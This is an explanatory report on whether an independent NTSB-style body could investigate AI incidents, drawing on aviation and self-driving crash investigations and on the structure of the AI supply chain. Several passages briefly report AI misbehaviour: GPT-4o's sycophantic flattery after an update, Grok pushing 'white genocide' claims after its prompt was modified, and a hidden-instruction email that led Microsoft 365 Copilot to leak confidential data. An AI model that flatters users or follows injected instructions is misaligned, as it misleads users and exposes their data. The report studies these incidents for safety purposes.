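# Independent investigation of AI incidents: could an accident investigation body cover a few developers and thousands of deployers?

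## Accident investigation and the AI supply chain

An accident investigation body is a public body that finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but doesn't make rules or assign liability. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents and a smaller number on roads, railways, pipelines and at sea. In 2024 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommended a similar independent agency for artificial intelligence (AI), which would find the root causes of significant incidents and propose safety measures. Whether this approach would suit AI depends on how transport investigation works and on the structure of the AI industry, where a few firms build the strongest models and thousands of other organisations use them.

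### Causes, rules and liability

After an airliner crash, investigators try to find out why it happened. Regulators decide whether anybody broke the rules and whether the rules need changing. Courts settle who owes compensation and, occasionally, who committed a crime. Transport law keeps the search for causes separate from the work of regulators and courts, although all three want much the same evidence.

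Part of the reason is a conflict of interest. Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 as an independent agency inside the new Department of Transportation, and moved it out of the department in 1974. The department regulates transport, and an accident may reveal deficiencies in the system it oversees, as NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains. Investigators who answered to the department would sometimes have had to fault their own employer's rules.

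The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes NTSB investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", which do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Other federal agencies can investigate the same accident for their own purposes, but they take no part in deciding its probable cause. Except where investigators suspect a crime, the NTSB has the first right to the wreckage and the witnesses, and it alone decides how to test the evidence. It also has compulsory access, a legal power to obtain records, systems or testimony without the holder's consent. Its investigators can issue subpoenas, enter property, copy records and remove wreckage.

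The NTSB issues safety recommendations, which are published requests for a specific change. It has no power to order changes, so the recipient may refuse. An injured passenger also cannot use the NTSB's conclusions to win damages, because the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in civil damages suits over the matters it covers.

### Why witnesses talk

The other reason for the separation is candour. In August 2015 a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during an air show at Shoreham, in southern England, killing eleven people. The pilot survived. The police investigated, as did the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which is part of Britain's transport ministry. The chief constable then asked for some of the AAIB's material.

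In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the High Court of Justice treated the pilot's statements to the AAIB differently from film taken by cameras in the cockpit. Mr Justice Singh refused to disclose the statements. He held that disclosure would have a "chilling effect" on future witnesses and would be unfair, since the AAIB can compel answers and the police cannot. He did release the film. The cameras had been installed voluntarily, for leisure and commercial reasons, and he doubted that pilots would stop installing them. He distinguished the film from the flight recorders that operators normally have a legal duty to carry.

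By that reasoning, records that an AI company keeps for its own business look like the cockpit film, and an engineer's account of why her team skipped a test looks like the pilot's statement. Records that a company keeps only because a safety law requires them would be a harder case.

The judge took the chilling effect to be obvious. He may well have been right, but the evidence for it is patchier than the legal texts suggest. His judgment mentions a 2010 Canadian appeal in which the court allowed disclosure of a cockpit recording and noted that nobody had produced evidence of any such effect. The better evidence comes from reporting schemes. A 2001 law in Denmark made aviation safety reports confidential and protected those who filed them from prosecution. Flight reports then rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive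 Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), but the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection cannot explain the whole increase. In the Netherlands, reports from air traffic controllers fell by half after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol airport, the aviation journalist Moxon wrote. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, a study of how organisations learn from incidents, found large increases in reporting in every system that had moved to confidentiality.

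These figures count people who came forward unprompted and don't measure how frank witnesses are under subpoena. They are therefore most relevant to near-misses (events that could have become incidents but did not), which an investigator may never hear about unless somebody reports them voluntarily.

One near-miss of this kind shaped American practice. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The NTSB found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly cleared the summit. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, responded by asking NASA to run a confidential reporting system, because NASA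 neither enforces the rules nor investigates accidents. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

### From developer to user

In AI, a developer is a firm that trains a model and holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run and test the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product or work. There are often other companies between the developer and the deployer.

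*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, and gives generic advice when it cannot reach the records. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a browser or a database.) Suppose an online shop uses this agent. A developer trained the model. A cloud company runs it and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The shop adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and connects the agent to its returns policy and order records.

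A customer asks a shop's AI agent how long she has to return a heater. The order system is busy and rejects the agent's lookup. The agent tells her 60 days, the shop's usual limit. Because she relies on that answer, she misses the 14-day limit for clearance items like her heater and loses her money.

| Party | What it contributed | What it probably holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The trained model | Weights, training records, a list of changes between versions |
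| Cloud company | Computers and the API | Times of requests, the model version that answered |
| Shop (deployer) | System prompt, data, tools | The prompt, its own code, the rejected lookup, the conversation |
| Customer | The question, and the decision to wait | The answer she saw, and what she did next |

The cause could lie in several places. The shop may have set too low a limit on lookups, or forgotten to tell the agent to admit when a lookup fails. Or the developer's training may have rewarded confident answers, in which case the same model is probably misleading customers at other shops too. This would be a shared cause, meaning a fault in one model that produces incidents at many deployers.

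Some AI incidents do share a cause. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Ezell and colleagues recount OpenAI's explanation that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Since even the developer had to hypothesise, a deployer had little chance of finding the cause. But many faults don't originate in a model's weights. The following month, after somebody modified its system prompt, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who examined only Grok's weights would have missed the cause.

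Companies in an AI supply chain often cannot see each other's work. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can add its own system prompt but sees only the part it wrote. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a related problem, which is that a firm building on another company's model cannot probe it as it could its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when two companies' components are combined. In those cases, even a cooperative company would not have the explanation in its own files.

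### Logs, transcripts and replay

Logs are stored records of what a system received, produced and did. A transcript is the full record of one model run, including its outputs, its use of tools and, where kept, its written reasoning. In the heater case the transcript would show the rejected lookup, and perhaps a line of reasoning in which the agent settled on the usual 60 days. Investigators should read such lines carefully, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. For a complex agent they would need much more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists, among other items, the agent's permissions, its memory, the versions of its tools and any messages it exchanged with other agents.

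A public account of an incident can omit much of what a transcript would show. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described the attack. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from those advisories whether the model had misidentified the hidden instructions as a request from its user or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, two faults that probably need different fixes.

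Replay means running a model again in a reconstruction of an incident to see how often the behaviour recurs and what changes it. Aviation has no close equivalent, because a crash can't be repeated with the same aircraft. An investigator could ask the model the heater question a thousand times, with the order system working and down, and with and without the shop's prompt. Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so investigators can use replay to find out whether a bad answer was rare or is what the model nearly always gives. They need the exact model version and settings, which the developer or the cloud company controls, and the complete inputs, many of which come from the deployer.

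It also requires that the records still exist. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The heater customer would discover her problem after the 30 days had passed.

### What counts as an incident

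In aviation, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. "Incident" is used more broadly in AI, for an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it, so it includes many events that would count as accidents in aviation.

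Official definitions of an AI incident differ mostly over whether harm must already have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as requiring actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly caused harm. The paper found no widely adopted system for collecting near-misses in AI. A shop that catches its AI agent inventing a refund rule today is therefore in roughly the same position as that other airline in the autumn of 1974, able to tell its own staff but without an established way to warn other companies.

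### The question and three tests

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the proportion of developers to deployers that one accident investigation body might have to cover. The researchers started from 36 large model providers and traced reported deals and dependencies through news articles, press releases and company blogs. After dropping rarely mentioned organisations, they were left with about 4,500. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that involved models, those ties were about as concentrated as if 28 companies had shared them equally.

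Those numbers are rough. The search began with the big providers, which makes them look central, and the 4,500 include investors, universities and government agencies as well as deployers. The true number of deployers must be far higher, because a shop that buys API access with a credit card doesn't announce it. An investigator would have only a few developers to check for a fault in a model, and finding it once could protect thousands of deployers. But the harm and much of the evidence turn up in thousands of places.

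Three tests bring this down to particular cases: caseload, access to evidence, and effect on rules.

It is unclear whether an investigation body of realistic size could keep up with the caseload. The NTSB investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents between 1967 and 2024, or roughly 2,700 a year, and it has a settled definition of a single accident. AI has no settled unit for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. If the heater fault recurs at 400 shops, an investigation body might have 400 cases or one, and it may not know which until somebody has found the cause.

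Access to evidence depends on whether investigators can get the deployer's logs and run the developer's model before either party deletes anything, and on whether they can compel this access or must rely on voluntary cooperation.

Effect on rules means whether an investigation changes anything beyond the company that had the incident. Recommendations can work without legal force. Recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 NTSB recommendations that are now closed. That figure excludes about 2,800 that were still open, and a recommendation that one airline adopts may never reach its competitors. If incidents at several deployers share a cause in the same model, the developer's repair could reach every deployer of that model at once, but nothing would oblige other developers to avoid the same mistake.

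## The National Transportation Safety Board and the 2025 Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB finished its investigation on 27 January 2026. It attributed much of the cause to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which would also have to act on most of the NTSB's advice. Nearly two years after the collision, Congress was still deciding how much of that advice to make law.

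### Two minutes over the Potomac

The helicopter crew were on a yearly check flight with night vision goggles. They were following a published helicopter route, Route 4, south along the river at low altitude. American Airlines flight 5342, operated by a smaller carrier, PSA Airlines, was arriving from Wichita, Kansas. In the airport tower, one controller was handling the helicopters and the aeroplanes landing and taking off. The controller asked the airliner's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, and they agreed. The approach to runway 33 ran close to Route 4.

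According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller then told the helicopter crew about the airliner when it was still 6.5 nautical miles away, one set of lights among several. The instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a practice known as visual separation. The controller agreed. About a minute and a half later, 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was talking, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot again reported the traffic in sight. The airliner's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before the two aircraft collided, 278 feet above sea level.

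The helicopter crew said they could see an aeroplane that they hadn't positively identified. The NTSB spent much of its year-long investigation asking why that mistake was likely at that spot and why nothing else caught it, whereas an inquiry into fault might have stopped with the crew.

### An agency outside the department

American accident investigation began inside government departments. Congress gave the job to the Department of Commerce in 1926, and it passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, on the view that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other. The Act also made the NTSB responsible for evaluating how well other agencies look after transport safety. This evaluation was a large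 part of its work on the Washington collision, because the FAA had drawn the helicopter route, ran the tower and was supposed to review both.

The agency's independence has limits. The president nominates its five board members, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and Congress approves its funding. The agency also has some role in punishment, because it hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties and the loss of their certificates. It received 284 such cases in 2025.

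The NTSB is a small agency for its reputation. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), it asked for $145 million and 445 full-time staff, the same as the year before. Retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze had cut the workforce to 412 by June 2025. Pay and benefits account for about 73 per cent of the budget. The office that includes the laboratories where specialists read out recorders and examine broken parts costs nearly $17 million a year.

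### How 400 people handle 1,300 accidents

Congress decided much of the NTSB's caseload in advance. The agency must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, however minor, but it selects only a few road crashes. It investigates accidents to passenger trains, and freight train accidents that kill somebody or do significant damage. Similar thresholds apply to ships and pipelines. The agency can also investigate accidents that are catastrophic or that keep recurring. It takes on more than 1,300 new accidents a year, most of them in aviation. That is well below the average since 1967, but still about three for every employee.

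The NTSB manages its caseload by investigating very few cases in depth. The five board members vote on the reports on the most important ones, usually after a public meeting. Staff issue the other reports under delegated authority.

| NTSB output in 2025 | All transport | Aviation only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports adopted by the board members | 18 | 7 |
| Reports issued by staff | 1,418 | 1,350 |
| Domestic investigations with a launch | 242 | 166 |
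| New safety recommendations | 131 | 39 |

A launch means the agency sends investigators out, which it does for perhaps one aviation accident in eight. If a private pilot runs off a grass strip and breaks a wing, an investigator can often work from photographs, records and telephone interviews, and write a short report with a probable cause. The agency's whole budget divided by its number of reports is about $100,000 per report, but a midair collision costs far more to investigate than a broken wing.

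Nearly all the recommendations come from the few large cases. Of the 1,357 aviation reports in 2025, six led to new recommendations. The short reports are still useful because the 1974 Act also made the NTSB responsible for the official census of aviation accidents, and a pattern across many small accidents can prompt a safety alert or a special study. An AI investigation body might depend on short reports more than the NTSB does. A problem in one model could first appear in dozens of short reports from different deployers, none of which would justify a full investigation alone.

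Which accidents go to the board depends partly on how bad they could have been and partly on how much there is to learn, not only on the number of deaths. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 flown by Alaska Airlines shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB gave the accident a full investigation, found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and made 19 new recommendations. Eight people had minor injuries, but all 177 aboard could have died, and a fault in a factory's procedures may affect many other aircraft.

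Even with this sorting, the agency can't do everything that Congress has asked of it. Its annual report has a 20-page appendix of accident investigations that the agency did not complete, including mandatory investigations of railway and pipeline accidents.

Large investigations usually take 12 to 24 months. The door plug investigation took almost 18, and the one into the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge, which the container ship *Dali* struck in March 2024, took 20. The Washington investigation was quick by comparison, but the agency gave it exceptional resources. In the time a large investigation takes, an AI developer might replace the model under investigation several times. An inquiry could still work, but investigators would have to secure a copy of the model's weights, or a promise to preserve them, in the first few days.

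### Wreckage, recorders and witnesses

Investigators work fastest early in an investigation, when evidence can still disappear. Within five days of the collision the NTSB and a US Navy salvage team were lifting the airliner out of the Potomac, and on 6 February they recovered the helicopter. By 14 February the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was briefing reporters on information from the flight recorders and air traffic control.

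The NTSB can do this without negotiation because it has compulsory access. Federal law gives cockpit recordings special protection by forbidding the NTSB to release the audio, although it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. In return for this protection, pilots accept a microphone that runs throughout their working day and may record their last words.

Legal powers can't produce a record that doesn't exist. In the door plug case, investigators lacked two records. Boeing workers had opened the plug during manufacture without creating the removal record that the company's own process required, and the cockpit recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the accident. A subpoena would likewise fail to produce transcripts that an AI company had already deleted.

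Testimony was at least as important as the recorders in the Washington case. Investigators interviewed Army helicopter pilots and learned that most of them wrongly believed that staying at or below a route's published altitude kept them clear of aeroplanes using the airport. No instrument could have recorded that belief. In the summer of 2025 the NTSB also questioned witnesses in a public hearing that lasted 33 hours over three days.

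Pilots who admit to such a misunderstanding may be helping somebody who intends to sue the Army. The law reduces that risk by barring the use of the NTSB's report, including its analysis and probable cause, in damages suits. But lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, and NTSB staff can testify about what they found, though not about their opinion of what it means. The families of the dead can therefore use the same radar tracks and transcripts as the NTSB, but have to prove the cause themselves.

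An AI body could make the same distinction. A customer who lost money could obtain the log of the failed lookup, but the investigators' opinion about why the model gave an unsupported answer would be inadmissible in court.

### The party system

Sikorsky, which built the Black Hawk, knows the helicopter's altimeters better than anyone at the NTSB. The NTSB gets such knowledge through its party system, which lets manufacturers, operators and others contribute experts to an investigation under its direction. Twelve days after the collision, it named eleven parties, listed on its case page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. They included the FAA, the Army, PSA Airlines, Sikorsky, the airport authority, and unions for controllers, pilots, flight attendants and machinists. Canada's investigators joined separately, with the firm now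 responsible for the airliner's design as their adviser.

The parties' experts join working groups. The Washington case had 13 of these, on subjects such as air traffic control, aircraft systems and human performance, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an article in the pilots' union magazine. A party has to send people with technical knowledge and can't send lawyers or insurers. The parties see the factual evidence as it comes in and may propose conclusions at the end, but they don't help write the NTSB's analysis or vote on the cause.

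Most parties have something to lose from the result, and this led to the best-known failure of the party system. On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747, TWA Flight 800, exploded off Long Island and killed 230 people. The NTSB concluded that vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited, and part of its investigation concerned how the tank had become so hot. Boeing, which was a party, had studied heat in the same tank in 1980 for the US Air Force, which flew a military version of the 747. It withheld the study from the investigators until 1999, when they had already spent almost three years on the problem.

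RAND, a research institute, published a review of the NTSB's methods in 2000. It found that the parties had conflicts of interest, particularly because they expected lawsuits over the same accidents, but also had expertise the NTSB couldn't get anywhere else. RAND therefore wanted the agency to keep the system but reduce the parties' influence by calling more often on independent specialists from universities and government laboratories.

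The Washington investigation is a fairly encouraging test. The FAA and the Army were both parties, and the NTSB found serious fault with both. The parties' conflicting interests must have helped. The controllers' union had reason to point out how the FAA staffed the tower, and the FAA had reason to ask how the Army trained its pilots. If one organisation had left out an awkward document, another might well have known about it.

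That protection works only where the parties' knowledge overlaps. In the TWA 800 case, the other parties could not ask Boeing for a study they had never heard of. An AI developer would usually be in Boeing's position. Deployers could use their own logs to contradict it about what a model had told their customers, but they could not contradict it about its training records or internal tests. A party system for AI would probably include the developer's engineers, as it should, but investigators would still need the power to search the developer's files and enough skill to know what to look for.

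### Why nothing caught the mistake

The board adopted its final report on 27 January 2026, with 74 findings (Homendy later counted 75). Many of them concern decisions made long before the flight. The FAA had put Route 4 close to the approach to runway 33 without a procedure to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart, and it had not carried out the regular reviews of the route that its own rules required. Controllers had come to rely on pilots to avoid each other by eye, at night, against city lights. The airport accepted more arrivals than its tower could comfortably handle.

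The helicopter was also flying above the maximum altitude for the route. The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far off a barometric altimeter can be while still within tolerance. Because of poor radio reception, the crew did not hear that the airliner was circling to a different runway, so they had no reason to expect an aeroplane where it was.

Several sets of safety data had shown the risk of a collision, and controllers had raised it repeatedly. The Army had evidence that its helicopters regularly flew too high. But the FAA, the Army and the airlines did not combine or analyse their data effectively. Before the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974, airlines had no channel for sharing such warnings. By 2025 the channels existed and reports were coming in, but the organisations with the power to act still did not act on the warnings. If AI ever gets a proper system for collecting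 near-miss reports, someone will also need to be responsible for reading them across companies.

The NTSB tested several possible remedies by simulation, the closest aviation comes to replay. Much of this work concerned Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its position, and an aircraft with ADS-B In receives the positions of others and shows them to the pilots. The helicopter was not transmitting. Investigators found its transponder switched on, with settings that had been faulty since it was installed, though some news coverage attributed the lack of transmission to secrecy.

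The NTSB concluded that the helicopter's lack of an ADS-B signal made no difference to what the airliner's crew could see, although it had looked like an obvious cause. The airliner had no ADS-B In, so its pilots couldn't have received the signal. The signal would not have improved the controller's information either.

Other equipment would have made the collision less likely. The airliner's collision-warning system worked as designed, but it does not give pilots instructions to climb or descend at low altitude. When the investigators simulated the same flight paths with a newer system, altered to give such instructions lower down, the risk of a collision fell by more than 90 per cent. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots rarely looked at the tablets on these routes, and their helmets couldn't play the audio warnings.

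The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first in its statement of probable cause, together with the failure to review it and the reliance on visual separation. The helicopter crew's failure to keep clear comes next, followed by the overloaded tower and the Army's altimeters. The last two minutes before the collision suggest a very different account, with different remedies, but retraining one squadron would not have moved the route.

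### Fifty recommendations

In March 2025, about five weeks into the investigation and before its final report, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever aeroplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction, and to provide an alternative route. The FAA had restricted the airspace straight after the accident, and on 14 March it removed that section of the route from its charts. The NTSB recorded this as exceeding what it had asked for.

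The final report added 50 recommendations. Thirty-three went to the FAA, eight to the Army, five to the military's aviation policy board, two to the Department of Transportation, and one each to the department's inspector general and a technical standards body. Some were modest, such as a limit on how long a tower supervisor can stay in position without a break. Others would need new technology, such as a way to alert pilots and controllers when two radio transmissions block each other. Several applied well beyond Washington. For example, the NTSB asked the FAA to have towers at the country's busier airports check that they leave enough space between arriving aircraft, and to publish the results.

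The most contested recommendation was to require ADS-B In on every aircraft that already has to carry ADS-B Out. The NTSB had made similar recommendations several times over two decades, including after a 2019 midair collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The FAA had never adopted them. In its final report, the NTSB listed the failure to implement its earlier recommendations, including those on ADS-B In, as a contributing factor in the Washington collision.

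Congress considered two rival bills. The ROTOR Act, which focused on ADS-B, passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025 but met resistance in the House over cost. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transport committee, argued that the requirement would burden private flying. Homendy answered that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400. The cost for an airliner is closer to $50,000, or about $15 million for a fleet of 300. The bill needed a two-thirds majority under the House's fast-track procedure and fell one vote short.

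The House's alternative was the ALERT Act, whose sponsors wanted to address all 50 recommendations. On 26 February 2026 the NTSB (2026) wrote to them that it could not support the bill because many of its main provisions, including those on ADS-B In, fell short of the board's recommendations. The sponsors met the agency's staff and rewrote the text. A month later, the NTSB accepted in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would address its recommendations once the departments had carried it out. The House passed the bill in April by 396 to 10.

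The two chambers then spent months trying to reconcile their bills. In July, Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the safety gaps. Meanwhile, the FAA was answering the recommendations one by one. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to reply to the NTSB in writing within 90 days and to give reasons if it refuses.

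In September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, Reuters). The NTSB uses that label when a recipient disagrees, offers an alternative that wouldn't solve the problem, or takes too long. The FAA had not necessarily carried out the other 22 recommendations. Reviews of helicopter routes were complete in four cities and under way in six, and the FAA had issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. It had not said whether it would write a rule on ADS-B In. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had told Reuters in July that the FAA could go ahead without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

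That direction now looks likely. On 7 December 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate committees announced a compromise, which keeps the name ROTOR Act. They expected to attach it to a large year-end bill, possibly one to fund the government, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Neither chamber had voted on it yet.

The compromise would make ADS-B In compulsory by 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). It would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without transmitting their position, so that routine and proficiency flights no longer qualify. The FAA would have a year to rewrite its regulations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). If the bill passes and the deadlines are met, the equipment will be in place about six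 years after the collision and more than two decades after the NTSB first asked for it.

### Advice without authority

The NTSB's long-run record looks much better than this, with recipients carrying out 82 per cent of closed recommendations. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. But these figures count a small change in a manual the same as a new device on every airliner, so they reveal little about how often recipients carry out expensive recommendations. They also leave out open recommendations, and a hard one can stay open for years. If recipients had carried out none of the open ones, the share would drop to roughly two-thirds of the more than 15,700 recommendations the agency has issued since 1967.

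A board without rule-making power is most effective when the recipient already wants to act and needs to know what to do. Its work can also prompt changes without a formal recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025, compared with 131 new recommendations. That is the agency's own count, and some of those organisations would no doubt have acted anyway. The NTSB's influence on the Route 4 restrictions is similarly uncertain, because the FAA imposed the first ones before the NTSB asked for anything.

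The NTSB can also shape debates that others have to decide. The ALERT Act changed after the board refused to support it. The board had no vote or veto, but a House committee that claimed to be implementing its recommendations could hardly ignore its opinion that the bill didn't do so. This influence depends on the board's reputation for getting the facts right and on its having no powers or budget at stake in the outcome.

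The NTSB cannot make anyone pay for what it recommends. There is a case for leaving it that way. The board doesn't have to weigh the price of a recommendation against everything else the money could buy, and when senators asked Homendy about the cost of ADS-B In, she called human life "priceless". A regulator can't write rules on that basis. If the board could issue orders, it would have to start weighing costs too, and airlines would treat its investigators as people who might ground their fleets. The drawback of the separation is that a regulator can also put off a good recommendation for a bad reason, and in this case 67 people died while one had yet to be adopted.

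The effect of recommendations from an AI investigation body would depend heavily on who receives them. Most of the recommendations from the Washington collision investigation went to one agency that can set binding rules for every American airline and is legally required to respond. An AI developer is a private company and would have no such duty unless a new law created one, and a deployer with ten employees might not even read a recommendation sent to it.

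The NTSB also had help from victims' families, which an AI body could seldom count on. On 17 November 2026 families stood on the Capitol lawn around 67 empty chairs, and many had already made several trips to press for the bill. Some AI incidents might lead to similar grief and persistence, but a fault that costs 400 customers the price of a heater would not, even if it were spread across the whole economy. A recommendation to fix such a fault would have to succeed without that support.

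## NTSB investigations of self-driving and driver-assistance crashes

Cars are one of the few AI products that an established accident investigator already covers. But the NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate, and it has investigated few that involved self-driving vehicles. In April 2026, its running list, *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, had two completed and two open cases. The agency has also investigated several crashes of cars with driver assistance, which a person has to supervise.

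### The regulator and the investigator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. It sets standards, investigates defects and can force manufacturers to recall cars. Much of its information about automation comes from the companies themselves. Since June 2021, a standing order has required certain manufacturers and operators to report some kinds of crash, as Espeland (2026) explains in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*. The order covers both driver assistance (Level 2) and systems that do all the driving.

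The two agencies often look at the same crash. On 23 January 2026 a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo reported the crash that day and that NHTSA opened an evaluation five days later because of the report. NHTSA has to decide whether the cars have a defect, while the NTSB is trying to establish why the crash happened and what anyone, including NHTSA, should change. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports the NTSB's early findings that the girl ran out between two stopped vehicles and that the robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph before it braked.

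### Six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's most detailed study of self-driving software concerns an Uber test car that killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own software and sensors, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel as a safety driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

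| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
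| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

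The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but took no action for the next second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would merely reduce the severity. By then the collision could not be prevented, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

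Uber supplied the logs and a playback of the sensor data, and the investigators could check some of this data against Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had separately recorded the car's movements. The two sets of data matched. The safety driver said she had been attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records were inconsistent with her account. Records that the police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

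The NTSB also had something close to a replay of the crash. Volvo simulated it with the car's standard emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during self-driving because the two companies' systems could interfere. The simulated car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which braked in time. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also tested a standard Volvo on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. An AI investigator would want a similar independent tester with access to the model's weights, so that the developer wasn't the only one able to rerun the model.

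### The safety driver and her employer

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

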